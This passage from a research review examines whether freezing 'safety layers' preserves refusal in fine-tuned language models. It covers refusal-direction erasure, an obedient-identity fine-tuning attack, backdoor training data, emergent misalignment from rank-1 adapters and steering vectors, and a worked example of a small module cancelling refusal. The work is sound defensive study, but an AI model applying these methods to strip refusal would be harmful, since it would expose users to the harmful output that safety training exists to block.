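More than one set of components works. When Siu and colleagues began leaving components out of the erasure, omitting any single one made no noticeable difference, because erasing the direction from the rest was enough. Several components were often equally dispensable, so the team reran the search, choosing among them at random. Eight to 12 components were selected in every run, and three to nine others varied between runs with little effect on the result. Erasing the direction only from the components that the search had rejected did almost nothing in Gemma-2-2B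 and Phi-4-mini, where the rate of harmful answers was 1.6% and 3.3%. The rate was 17.8% in Mistral-Small-3.2 and 34.6% in Qwen3-4B, so a substantial part of the refusal signal in those two models comes from outside the selected components.

### Which depths are comparable

The table below collects these results. Its recovery depths are averages at 100 harmful examples.

| Measurement | Model | Layers found | Layers in model | Relative depth |
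|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle gap, then scaling a range | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 32 | 0.19–0.38 |
| Angle gap, then scaling a range | Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 | 32 | 0.19–0.44 |
| Angle gap, then scaling a range | gemma-2b-it | 6–11 | 18 | 0.33–0.61 |
| Angle gap, then scaling a range | Phi-3-mini | 11–15 | 32 | 0.34–0.47 |
| Scaling one layer | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 13 | 32 | 0.41 |
| Scaling one layer | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13 | 32 | 0.41 |
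| Scaling one layer | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18 | 28 | 0.64 |
| Recovery depth | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17 | 32 | 0.53 |
| Recovery depth | Tulu-3-8B | 15 | 32 | 0.47 |
| Recovery depth | OLMo-2-7B | 16 | 32 | 0.50 |
| Recovery depth | OLMo-2-13B | 21 | 40 | 0.53 |
| Recovery depth | Qwen2.5-14B | 31 | 48 | 0.65 |
| Recovery depth | Yi-1.5-9B | 39 | 48 | 0.81 |
| Erasing the refusal direction | Gemma-2-2B | 4–12 | 26 | 0.15–0.46 |
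| Erasing the refusal direction | Phi-4-mini | 4–13 | 32 | 0.13–0.41 |
| Erasing the refusal direction | Qwen3-4B | 6–18 | 36 | 0.17–0.50 |
| Erasing the refusal direction | Mistral-Small-3.2 | 8–16 | 40 | 0.20–0.40 |

Recovery depth differs between models even when it is measured the same way. Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B both have 48 layers, but their recovery depths are about eight layers apart, more than the spacing between tested layers can explain. A developer therefore can't assume that the boundary found in one model is at the same relative depth in another.

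Only two models in the table were measured by two methods. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scaling a range of layers gave layers 6 to 12, while scaling single layers gave layer 13, but the single-layer search did not include the early layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, single-layer scaling gave layer 13, and the average recovery depth ranged from layer 12 to layer 18, depending on the dose. In each model, the two methods gave the same general region but not the same boundary.

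The band in Llama-3-8B-Instruct (0.19 to 0.38) and the recovery depth of Yi-1.5-9B (0.81) are different quantities measured in different models, so the gap between them doesn't show that safety sits in different places. A band has a lower and an upper edge, but recovery depth gives only an upper edge, because copying the stream at a layer replaces what every layer up to that point has computed. For this reason, Lee and colleagues treat every layer from 0 to the recovery depth as part of the region to protect.

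The search ranges also favoured the middle of the network. Li and colleagues left out the layers below layer 11. Siu and colleagues left out everything above the target layer, so their method could not have found a component in the last 40% of any of the four models. Recovery depth has no such restriction, and it produced the deepest result in the table.

### Whether alignment training creates the difference

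The researchers also disagree about where models' distinction between harmful and harmless prompts comes from. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* found no gap between the two kinds of angle in models that had only been pretrained, and attributed the safety layers to later alignment training. On this account, a developer could preserve the band of safety layers as a unit.

Lee and colleagues tested the same question with probes. They gave three pretrained models and their aligned versions identical tokens, including the chat template, and trained a separate probe for each model at four relative depths from 0.3 to 0.75. The probes' AUROC was 0.907 to 0.944 in the pretrained models and 0.946 to 0.976 in the aligned ones. Alignment training raised AUROC in every comparison, but only by 0.026 to 0.043.

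A classifier that used only the words of the prompt scored 0.992 at distinguishing harmful requests in AdvBench from harmless ones in Alpaca, two popular datasets. Lee and colleagues therefore drew both kinds of prompt from a single collection. There, probes on the pretrained models beat the word-based classifier at every depth, so those models must represent something about harm beyond individual words.

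The two findings are compatible because an average angle and a probe's accuracy depend on different features of the stream. Suppose every prompt's vector consists of a shared part of length 1 and a random part of length 1, spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions. Two normal prompts would then form an angle of about 60°, and the random part would have a standard deviation of 1/64 along any one dimension. If malicious prompts were shifted by 4/64 along one dimension, or four standard deviations, a probe reading that dimension would rank a malicious prompt above a normal one more than 99% of the time. But the average angle between a normal and a malicious prompt would grow by only about 0.03°, far too little to see on a graph. A pretrained model's vectors could therefore separate the two kinds of prompt well without showing a gap in the average angles.

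Alignment training could open the gap by enlarging a distinction that pretraining had already created or by adding a new one. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* measures the angle at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found mostly the refusal signal. A model without refusal training is unlikely to produce that signal, so the gap may reflect preparation for refusal more than recognition of harm. No experiment has directly compared the two explanations.

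Probes separated harmful from harmless prompts about equally well at relative depths from 0.3 to 0.75, in both pretrained and aligned models, so their accuracy does not identify a particular band of safety layers. Evidence for such a band has to come from experiments that change the model and observe whether it refuses.

### What "located" means for premise 1

Those measurements differ even within one model. Lee and colleagues removed the refusal direction from different ranges of layers in four of their original models to find the last layer that writes it. That layer was above the recovery depth in two models and below it in the other two, and the rank correlation between the two depths was zero. The depth of the weight changes did not follow recovery depth either. When the number of harmful examples increased from 50 to 100, the depth that contains three quarters of the change (measured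 by squared size) moved upward in all four models, while the average recovery depth stayed the same.

Premise 1 holds in a weak form. Scaling certain middle layers changes how readily a model refuses, and erasing the refusal direction from certain components below the middle makes it comply, so these layers influence refusal in the model as it stands. Recovery depth supports the more conditional claim that, after a particular kind of damage, an intact state at that layer is enough for the remaining layers to produce a refusal.

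The placement argument assumes that a band of layers computes the safety behaviour, and protection would require that changes outside that band cannot abolish refusal. None of these measurements tests that. In Lee and colleagues' original models, removing the refusal direction from the final layer alone eliminated refusal, so even a signal that earlier layers have written correctly has to reach the end of the network intact. Lee and colleagues also cite research on factual knowledge, which found that the layer where restoring a state best recovers a fact was not the best layer for editing it.

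## Freezing the located layers: what it preserved

The most direct test of the placement argument is to freeze the band, fine-tune the rest of the model and count how many harmful requests it then answers. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* ran this test on four chat models from 2023 and 2024, freezing the band it had found in each. Its method, SPPFT (safely partial-parameter fine-tuning), prevented most of the damage to safety that full fine-tuning caused. Other researchers froze smaller parts of a model, or different layers, and some of those freezes also worked.

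### Training everything except the band

Fine-tuning consists of many small corrections. The model processes a batch of examples, and a number called the loss measures how far its predictions are from the desired answers. The gradient g is the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest, so each correction moves the weights a small step, of size η, the opposite way. SPPFT sets the gradient to zero inside the band:

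θ(band) ← θ(band)

θ(other layers) ← θ(other layers) − η g(other layers)

Every example still passes through the frozen layers, and the gradient for the layers below passes back through them. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the frozen band runs from layer 6 to layer 12, training can therefore adapt the layers below 6 to how the band processes their output.

SPPFT also needs less computation than full fine-tuning because it doesn't calculate or store updates for the frozen weights. The saving is modest, since the four frozen bands leave between 67% and 84% of the layers trainable. Because most layers are still trained, the experiments don't test the other design that the placement argument supports, which adds a small module to a completely frozen model.

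### Harmful answers after SPPFT

The test used 520 malicious questions and two measures. The harmful rate is the share of questions the model answers instead of refusing. The harmful score grades how harmful the replies are, which distinguishes vague answers from detailed instructions.

Three of the training sets threatened refusal, each more directly than the last. The first was ordinary instruction data. In the second, every answer opened with a phrase of agreement, the opposite of how a refusal usually begins. The third was backdoor data, which teaches a model to behave differently when a chosen trigger appears in the prompt. The table gives the average rise in harmful rate for each, in percentage points.

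| Training data | Rise after full fine-tuning | Rise after SPPFT | Share of the rise avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.53 | 3.51 | 86% |
| Answers that open with agreement | 58.03 | 2.84 | 95% |
| Backdoor | 57.93 | 4.42 | 92% |

On 520 questions, a rise of 58 points means about 300 more harmful answers, while a rise of 2.84 points means about 15. The rise after full fine-tuning was more than twice as large with the other two datasets as with the ordinary data, but the rise after SPPFT hardly changed. If freezing the band had only reduced the damage by a fixed proportion, SPPFT's rise should have more than doubled too.

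These averages could hide a model that did worse than the others. But because the four models rose by an average of 4.42 points, none can have risen by more than about 18 points unless another became safer. Even an 18-point rise would be less than a third of the average rise after full fine-tuning on the same data.

The results support the placement argument's conclusion for these models and datasets. They also give some support to premise 4, that a model can still learn what its developers want, because *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* reports that SPPFT maintained performance compared with full fine-tuning. This is not surprising, since at least two thirds of the layers were still trainable, and it provides little evidence about whether the position of a small adapter or memory layer affects how much it can learn.

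The paper also applied SPPFT to ordinary data with 5%, 10% or 20% malicious examples mixed in, and concluded overall that the method can preserve much of a model's security. Lee and colleagues later ran a harder test, training the same four models entirely on harmful requests and answers with the published bands frozen. The models then refused at most 19% of harmful requests.

SPPFT changes fewer weights than full fine-tuning, which is another reason not to read the table as proof that the band is special. The model might keep refusing because fewer weights changed, regardless of which layers were frozen. A matched freeze, which freezes the same number of layers elsewhere, can separate the effect of position from the effect of quantity.

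### Freezing neurons instead of layers

If only some weights in the band matter for safety, a developer could freeze those and leave more of the model free to learn. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* also tried freezing scattered "safety neurons", chosen by a method from Wei and colleagues (2024) that looks for weights that matter for safety but little for other abilities. This freeze failed to preserve refusal in the same tests that SPPFT passed. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) also notes, in its review of related work, that freezing identified safety-critical neurons does not generally prevent later fine-tuning attacks.

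A likely reason is that freezing part of a layer doesn't fix what the layer does. In simplified form, a feedforward network adds up the contributions of many neurons:

output = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + sₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is the vector that neuron i can write to the residual stream, and sᵢ is how strongly the neuron responds to the current token. Suppose the frozen neurons together write 3r on harmful requests, where r is the refusal direction. Training could cause unfrozen neurons in the same layer to write −3r on those requests. The layer would then contribute nothing to refusal, even though its safety neurons were unchanged. Freezing the whole layer prevents such cancellation within the layer.

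Freezing only some neurons doesn't meet the condition in premise 2, because training still changes the rest of the band. Its failure is therefore evidence against that narrower version of the proposal, but not against freezing whole layers.

Some researchers have nevertheless reported success with a small freeze. A team at NC State proposed the superficial safety alignment hypothesis, which treats safety training as teaching a model a fairly simple choice between fulfilling a request and refusing it. If the choice is simple, a small part of the network might be enough to make it. The team sorted the model's components into four groups:

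- Safety-critical units matter mainly for safe behaviour.
- Utility-critical units matter mainly for the model's other abilities.
- Complex units contribute to both.
- Redundant units contribute little to either.

An early version of the paper reported that freezing 7.5% of the components during fine-tuning let the model keep its safety while adapting to new tasks. The later abstract repeats the claim without the percentage. SPPFT froze between 16% and 33% of the layers. The NC State team concluded that the basic unit of safety is the neuron, whereas SPPFT treats a run of adjacent layers as the unit.

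The two experiments selected their components differently, which could explain why freezing succeeded at 7.5% but failed with the scattered neurons. A selection that includes components serving both safety and other abilities may leave fine-tuning fewer ways to weaken safety through the unfrozen components. The choice of training data could matter just as much. Freezing might preserve safety during ordinary fine-tuning but fail when the data push the model towards agreement, as they did in two of the SPPFT tests. Telling these explanations apart would require running both selections on the same model and data.

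Another approach is to move safety away from the weights that later training will change. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao et al. (2025) looked for neurons that strongly affected the output on every harmful query in a collection. (This is a different team from the Zhao and colleagues who separated harmfulness from refusal.) These neurons held less than 1% of the parameters and sat mostly in the first several layers. The team's method, RSN-Tune, separates the safety neurons from the "foundation neurons" that support the model's general abilities. Later training for a new task should mostly involve the foundation neurons, so it should do less damage to the safety neurons.

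RSN-Tune relies on predicting which weights later training will use. Freezing needs no such prediction, because it keeps the chosen weights fixed whatever the training data. However, RSN-Tune lets the developer fine-tune the model in the usual way afterwards.

Comparisons between such methods have to control for how much of the model they train, since training less usually does less damage. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) controls for this by allowing every method to update 10% of the parameters. One baseline updates a random 10% and freezes the rest. A carefully chosen set's success is evidence that the choice mattered only if the set beats this baseline.

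### Freezing the bottom layers

The strongest evidence that freezing layers outside the located band can work comes from research on forgetting. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) asked why an extensively safety-trained model can stop refusing harmful requests after training on a handful of new examples. They used an attack from Qi and colleagues that trains a model to present itself as an "absolutely obedient agent". The training examples need not contain harmful requests, because the new identity is enough to make the model more compliant.

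Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten of these examples for ten epochs, and the share of harmful AdvBench requests it resisted fell from 100% to 0%. They then had the original model write refusals to ten harmful instructions and trained the damaged model on those refusals, which brought its safety score back to about 99%.

Ten examples seem far too few to teach a model from scratch which of hundreds of requests are harmful. Zheng and colleagues therefore argue that the attack had not erased the model's knowledge. They say performance on a task depends on both underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the model's ability to apply that knowledge to the task. In their account, the attack disrupted task alignment and the ten refusals restored it. They call this loss of performance without loss of knowledge "spurious forgetting".

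For refusal, this account fits the earlier evidence that a model can still represent requests as harmful when harmful fine-tuning has made it stop refusing them. But the recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because the safety score counts only harmful requests. A model that had learned from the ten examples to refuse almost everything would also score close to 99%.

Zheng and colleagues built a test from invented biographies to separate knowledge from its use more cleanly. They trained a new model on the birthdays, employers and other details of 100,000 fictional people, then taught it to answer questions about them. Next they trained it on a second task, answering questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

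The model had kept the facts. When the researchers briefly retrained the model from any of those 150 steps on half of the original questions, it answered nearly all of the other half correctly. The retraining could not have supplied those answers, because the two halves did not overlap. Even at the end of the second task, this procedure recovered 96% accuracy.

During the first 150 steps, training changed the weights in much the same directions as when the model learned the original task, which suggests that it was undoing that learning. Later steps changed them in nearly perpendicular directions, especially in the bottom layers. Shifts in the model's internal states also seemed to begin near the bottom and spread upwards. This suggested that the disruption came from the bottom layers, so the team tried freezing them.

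In the identity attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the number of frozen layers made a very large difference:

| Bottom layers frozen | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| None | 99.80% |
| Three | 79.61% |
| Six | 1.15% |

AdvBench contains 520 harmful requests, so these rates correspond to about 519, 414 and 6 answers. Freezing three more of the 32 layers prevented roughly 400 harmful answers.

### Why freezing below the band might work

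The result counts against the idea that refusal survives because a particular band stays fixed. SPPFT froze layers 6 to 14 in the same Llama-2 model. The bottom six layers include at most one of those layers, depending on whether the count starts at zero or one. Training could therefore change nearly all of the published safety layers, and the model still refused almost every request.

If freezing the layers below the band can also preserve refusal, then a successful freeze, including SPPFT's, is poor evidence that the frozen layers are where the model computes refusal. This doesn't refute premise 3, which holds only that an unchanged band is enough to keep the model refusing. The experiments used different training data, so they can't show which freeze protects better.

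One possible explanation is that any sufficiently large freeze limits how far training can move the model. Zheng and colleagues analyse a simplified network in which each layer only multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds the result to the stream:

X(l) = (I + W(l)) X(l − 1)

The matrix I leaves its input unchanged. In their set-up, each W(l) has size at most δ and training changes it by at most ε, where both are small. Each layer can then enlarge its input by a factor of at most 1 + δ. A change to one layer shifts that layer's output by at most ε times its input, and the other L − 1 layers can enlarge the effect by at most (1 + δ) each. If training changes m of the L layers, the shift in the final output is therefore at most about

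m × ε × (1 + δ)^(L − 1) × (size of the original input)

Zheng and colleagues use a simple bound on the output's shift to argue that freezing the bottom layers may reduce forgetting. But the bound depends on how many layers training changes, not their position, so it would support freezing the top six layers just as well as the bottom six. Freezing six of the 32 layers also lowers the bound by only 19%, far too little to explain a drop from 519 harmful answers to 6. A small reduction in the shift could have a large effect if refusal switches on or off at a threshold, but the bound gives no reason to expect the threshold in that range.

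Position might matter because every layer above the bottom ones depends on their output. With the bottom six frozen, the residual stream that enters the next layer for a given text is exactly what it was before training. The safety layers then receive their original input, though their own weights may change. SPPFT instead freezes the weights of the safety layers and lets training alter the layers that supply their input. Both methods preserved refusal in their own tests, so neither the original input nor the original weights seem to be necessary when the training data are mild enough.

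The identity attack may also have been unusually easy to contain. A model can learn ten similar examples by slightly changing how it introduces itself, and the layers above the sixth may have been able to make that change without disturbing refusal. Training on varied harmful answers would be more likely to change how those layers respond to harmful requests. Freezing the top six layers instead, and training on the same ten examples, would show how much the result depended on freezing the bottom six.

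A developer can freeze the bottom layers without first finding the safety band. The developer still has to choose how many layers to freeze, and the difference between freezing three and freezing six shows that this choice can matter a great deal. In the biography experiment, the bottom layers changed direction most clearly in the later phase of training, when the model was learning facts about the new people, so freezing those layers could make such facts harder to learn.

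Freezing helped the model retain what it had learned before. In that experiment, it raised accuracy after sequential training from 11% to 44%, while the other methods that used no old training data reached at most 22%. But 44% was far below the nearly perfect score from before the second task. Mixing some of the old data into the new training also restored performance, though this only works if the developer has kept that data.

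## Why layers that are not changed can still lose their effect

In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, a model kept refusing even though training could change nearly all of its published safety layers. A model can also stop refusing when its safety layers have not changed. Premise 2 is that a band with unchanged weights keeps computing the same thing, and premise 3 is that the model then keeps refusing. Both look doubtful when we follow a request through the residual stream.

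### Below, inside and above the band

Freezing a layer's weights preserves the function it computes, but its output also depends on the input it receives from the layers below. For example, a jailbreak that rewords a request can suppress the harmfulness signal without changing any weights.

A module placed below the safety-mediating layers can weaken their effect without changing them, because its output becomes part of their input. Even if those layers are frozen, training can still adjust the module to how they respond.

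Premise 2 does not cover an adapter inside the band. It also does not cover a memory layer inserted between two of the band's frozen layers, though this is less obvious because all the original weights stay the same. The memory layer changes the input to the band's upper layers and can also cancel the lower layers' output.

A module above the band can't affect how the band processes the prompt. Information moves only upwards through the layers and from earlier tokens to later ones, so for the same text the band receives the same input as before and writes the same result. So premise 2 holds in both senses, but premise 3 can still fail because the stream is a sum, and a later module can cancel what the band wrote by adding its negative.

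The band's states stay identical only as long as the text does. If the new model opens with "Sure" where the old one wrote "I", the band receives the beginning of a compliant answer. Lee and colleagues cite earlier findings that alignment is concentrated in the first few tokens of an answer, so changing the opening can greatly affect the rest. Processing the new text could also help safety, because an unchanged band may detect harm in the answer itself. Chua and colleagues saw such signals return during jailbroken answers, though even a strong refusal signal did not reliably stop the answer.

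The module's position also affects monitoring. A detector that reads the band at the end of the prompt works as well as it did before the update if the module is above the band, but it may fail along with the refusal if the module is below.

### A worked example

Suppose the band reads a harmfulness signal of strength s and writes 4s along the refusal direction. The model refuses if the total along that direction exceeds 2 after the last layer. A harmful request normally gives s = 1.0.

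| What changes | Signal reaching the band | Band writes | Module above writes | Final value | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 4.0 | – | 4.0 | Yes |
| A module below cuts the signal | 0.3 | 1.2 | – | 1.2 | No |
| An adapter inside lowers the factor from 4 to 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | – | 1.5 | No |
| A module above writes against the band | 1.0 | 4.0 | −3.0 | 1.0 | No |
| Smaller changes both below and above | 0.7 | 2.8 | −1.0 | 1.8 | No |

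Only the adapter inside the band changes the band's effective weights. In the last row, neither change alone would take the final value below the threshold, since it would be 2.8 with only the lower module and 3.0 with only the upper one. A model that receives many updates could therefore pass a refusal test after each one until another small change takes the value below the threshold.

A very small module can write the −3. A rank-1 adapter is the product of a single column b and a single row a. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, write out what such an adapter does to the matrix W through which an attention layer writes to the stream. If o is the vector that W multiplies, the layer now adds

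Wo + (a · o) b

The adapter adds the fixed vector b, scaled by a · o, which measures how far o points along a. If b points along the refusal direction and a · o is negative on harmful requests, the adapter counteracts refusal on those requests. In Alpaca-7B, the model Wang and Veitch studied, the stream has 4,096 dimensions, so this adapter has 8,192 numbers. A memory layer could have the same effect if training added −3r to the value vectors of the entries it looks up for a harmful request, where r is the unit vector in the refusal direction.

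The module doesn't have to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If it wrote −3 on every request, the model would still answer the ordinary requests it already answered, so fine-tuning data without refusals would not correct the module.

### What the example leaves out

In real models, several directions can affect refusal independently, so cancelling one may leave other parts of the refusal signal in place.

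The layers above the band also read what it wrote, together with everything else in the stream, and may amplify or dampen it. They rescale the stream to a standard size before reading it, so a module that tripled the stream's length by writing in unrelated directions would shrink the rescaled refusal component to a third of its previous size without opposing it.

The example shows that refusal can disappear, but whether training removes it depends on the data. When the training examples contain harmful answers, any change that makes compliance more likely lowers the loss, so gradient updates strengthen that change in whichever weights are trainable. Harmless examples don't directly train the model to comply with harmful requests, which may be why freezing the band worked so well with ordinary instruction data. Both routes exist in real models, since harmful training confined to a few layers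 at either end of the network removed most refusals in most of the models that Lee and colleagues tested.

### Finding where a fact is stored and choosing where to edit it

The same problem appeared earlier in research on factual knowledge. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether the layers that seem to store a fact are the best ones to change when rewriting it. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

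To locate a fact they used causal tracing, which resembles the measurement of recovery depth. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run a prompt such as one asking which city the Space Needle is in, and record the model's internal states.
2. Add random noise to the tokens that name the subject. In this example, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001.
3. Copy the recorded states back into a few adjacent layers at one token, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

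They mainly edited facts with ROME, which changes one matrix in one feedforward network so that the model gives a chosen false answer. The change has rank 1, like the smallest adapter. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that it achieved, then compared each fact's score with its tracing results.

Tracing barely helped predict where an edit would work. At layer 6, the layer usually edited in this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues then tried four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, and three other editing methods, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage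 points.

The important result for placement is that edits worked at almost every layer. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Much of the variation therefore probably comes from the last layer's failures, and the figure of 94.7% does not mean there is one right layer. ROME changes only one layer, leaving the layers where tracing located the fact unchanged, and the model still gave the new answer. This is a counterexample to the factual version of premise 3.

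Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that earlier or later layers contribute. In their view, many layers could store a given fact and some happen to do so. One difficulty they point out with this idea is that swapping a model's layers badly damages it, so one would expect the point at which information enters the stream to matter.

Lee and colleagues apply the lesson to refusal, which differs from what Hase and colleagues studied. Hase and colleagues used short English prompts with a definite completion, in two fairly small models, and each edit replaced one fact. Their scoring also favours editing, because it rewards any rise in the false answer's probability. Removing refusal means changing the response to every kind of harmful request over a whole answer, which might demand more from a single layer. Even so, restoring refusal at one layer does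 not show that changes to other layers will leave it intact.

Wang and Veitch studied truthfulness, which is closer to safety. They began with a published method that finds the attention heads, the parallel units that make up a model's attention layers, whose output best separates true answers from false ones. The method selected 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 heads. Adding a fixed vector at each of these heads made the model's answers more truthful, and worked much better than doing the same at random sets of 16. By the usual standard, the method had found where the model represents truthfulness.

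Training the edits instead of computing them from averages removed the difference. A rank-1 adapter was restricted to the chosen heads and trained to prefer true answers. Random sets of heads often worked as well as the selected ones, and both came close to an adapter that could use all the heads. Five of 24 randomly chosen heads each matched the full adapter on their own, though none of the five separated true from false answers especially well.

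The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so the search may have found something real about how the model represents truth. But training could also change what the model says from other places. Fine-tuning is also an optimiser, so it can achieve more from an apparently unimportant position than an experiment that adds a simple averaged vector suggests. However, Wang and Veitch chose heads using only a probe, whereas the evidence for refusal bands includes experiments that change refusal.

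### How far one small module can reach

A module outside the band could also change much more than refusal. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which a model trained only to write insecure code can go on to endorse extremist politics, misogyny and rule by AI. Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment by asking the model harmless open-ended questions and counting the answers that a second model judges coherent but badly misaligned.

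A single adapter as small as rank 1 can cause emergent misalignment, a finding that Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, credit to Turner and colleagues (2025) and Soligo and colleagues (2025). Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *An Emergent Mirage*. They froze the original weights of Qwen2.5-14B and trained one rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice. The model's rate of misaligned answers to eight unrelated, harmless questions rose sharply.

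A smaller adapter can even make the problem worse. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code using adapters of different ranks, and collected 800 answers at each rank to questions unrelated to code. Models trained this way often answer in code anyway, so the table also gives the rate among coherent answers in prose.

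| Training on insecure code | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapters | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| Rank-8 adapters | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| Rank-32 adapters | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| Rank-64 adapters | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | about 0.3% | at most 1.6% |

The control was the same model trained to complete the same requests with secure code. In the main comparison, at rank 32, training on insecure code produced 3.3 percentage points more misaligned answers than training on secure code. With full fine-tuning, the difference was 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

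Drake and Eberstadt propose that a low-rank adapter has too little room to learn the narrow skill separately. The model already contains a direction associated with a misaligned character, and strengthening it also makes insecure code more likely, so this is the easiest way for the adapter to fit the data. A larger update can learn to write insecure code without strengthening that direction. Their measurements of the residual stream fit this explanation: training with rank-1 adapters moved the stream towards the direction, training with higher-rank adapters moved it less, and full fine-tuning moved it slightly away. They could also extract the direction from the pretrained model, before any assistant training.

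Small modules are not always riskier. In Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the rate stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which is openly harmful, made about 22% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers misaligned, reversing the earlier result for full fine-tuning. The adapters were also on all the linear layers, so the experiment shows the effect of rank, not position. Still, it undercuts the assumption that a confined learning module is safe because it is small. In Guo and colleagues' experiments on refusal, adapters did less damage than full fine-tuning.

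Changing a model's residual stream can make it answer harmful requests, even with no lasting change to its weights. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code and averaged the difference between its residual stream and the original model's on the same prompts. They then scaled up this difference and added it to the original model's residual stream at a few layers. In Qwen3.5-27B, this raised the share of harmful requests from the StrongREJECT set that received a coherent harmful answer from 0% to 23.3%, compared with 19.8% for the fine-tuned model. Difference vectors from a model trained on secure code caused no comparable rise.

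The added vector does roughly what b does in a rank-1 adapter, and the frozen layers above turn it into harmful text. Cao and colleagues applied it only while the model processed the prompt and generated the first few tokens. The rest of the answer was still harmful, partly because the model was continuing its own opening and partly because later tokens could still attend to the altered prompt states.

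Emergent misalignment is not inevitable, however. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that it appeared consistently in only two of the 12 open models tested, and that stopping training earlier avoided it in most cases while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. Rao and colleagues found it sensitive to superficial features of the data. A few dozen examples of good advice seemed to cure their model permanently, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

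### Whether a refusal band covers changes of character

A band of layers that a developer froze because refusal depends on it may or may not matter for a model's character more generally. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible for emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers. They trained three versions of the model on different kinds of bad advice, using rank-32 adapters throughout the network. For each version, they computed a misalignment direction and found the five heads that contributed most to it. All the heads were in layers 17 to 22, and three of the five, one in layer 18 and two in layer 21, were the same in every version.

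They then replaced the output of the five heads with what the original model's heads would have produced, and compared the result with that of replacing random heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After restoring the five heads | After restoring random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

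Each figure in the first two columns of results comes from 144 answers to only nine prompts, but the selected heads outperformed all ten random sets for every version. The heads lie at relative depths of about 0.5 to 0.6. This range overlaps with some refusal measurements in other models and is later than several others, including the SPPFT band in Llama-3-8B. The search covered only layers below 23, so it could not have found a later head. Cao and colleagues had most success adding their vectors at layers 22 to 25 of 64, a relative depth of about 0.35 to 0.4, but they tried only four groups of layers.

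None of these studies located refusal in the same model, so they can't show how much the two regions overlap. There may also be no single region to find. Soligo and colleagues reported that models trained on different bad advice converge on similar misalignment directions, but *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found little similarity between the directions for different subjects at any layer. If the second finding is right, protecting whatever carries the effects of bad financial advice may do little against bad medical advice.

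Protection may fail even when its target is well chosen. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) tried to prevent emergent misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B by controlling part of the stream directly. It used a sparse autoencoder, which describes the stream as a combination of many separate features, to pick 20 features at layer 20 that could both cause and repair misalignment. During fine-tuning on bad financial advice, it added a penalty whenever these features moved in the harmful direction. The strongest penalty reduced misaligned answers from 40% to 2.8%, though 12% of answers became incoherent. Freezing layers 21 to 32 as well reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 38% to 3% with almost no loss of coherence. Penalising randomly chosen features did not have the same effect.

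Those results came from one pass over the data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even with layers 21 to 32 frozen. The frozen layers couldn't have learned a way around the penalty, so the change had to come from layer 20 or below. Copying the original model's state into layer 20 at each generated token removed the misalignment, which confirms that the signal was present there. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then found new features at the same layer that could carry it, and penalising these too kept the rate lower. Their method was stricter than freezing a band of layers, because it constrained what the residual stream contained as well as which weights could change, but the misalignment still shifted to other directions in that stream during training.

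Tests of refusal may not reveal such changes. Rao and colleagues found no strong effect on StrongREJECT after training on risky financial advice, and concluded that emergent misalignment mostly changes how a model answers harmless questions. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on insecure code raised harmful answers on the same benchmark from 1.6% to 21.7% in Qwen2.5-32B but lowered them from 2.2% to 0.6% in Llama-3.1-8B. A developer who tested only refusal would have noticed the damage to the first model but might have judged the second slightly safer than before.

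## Freezing tested against harmful training data

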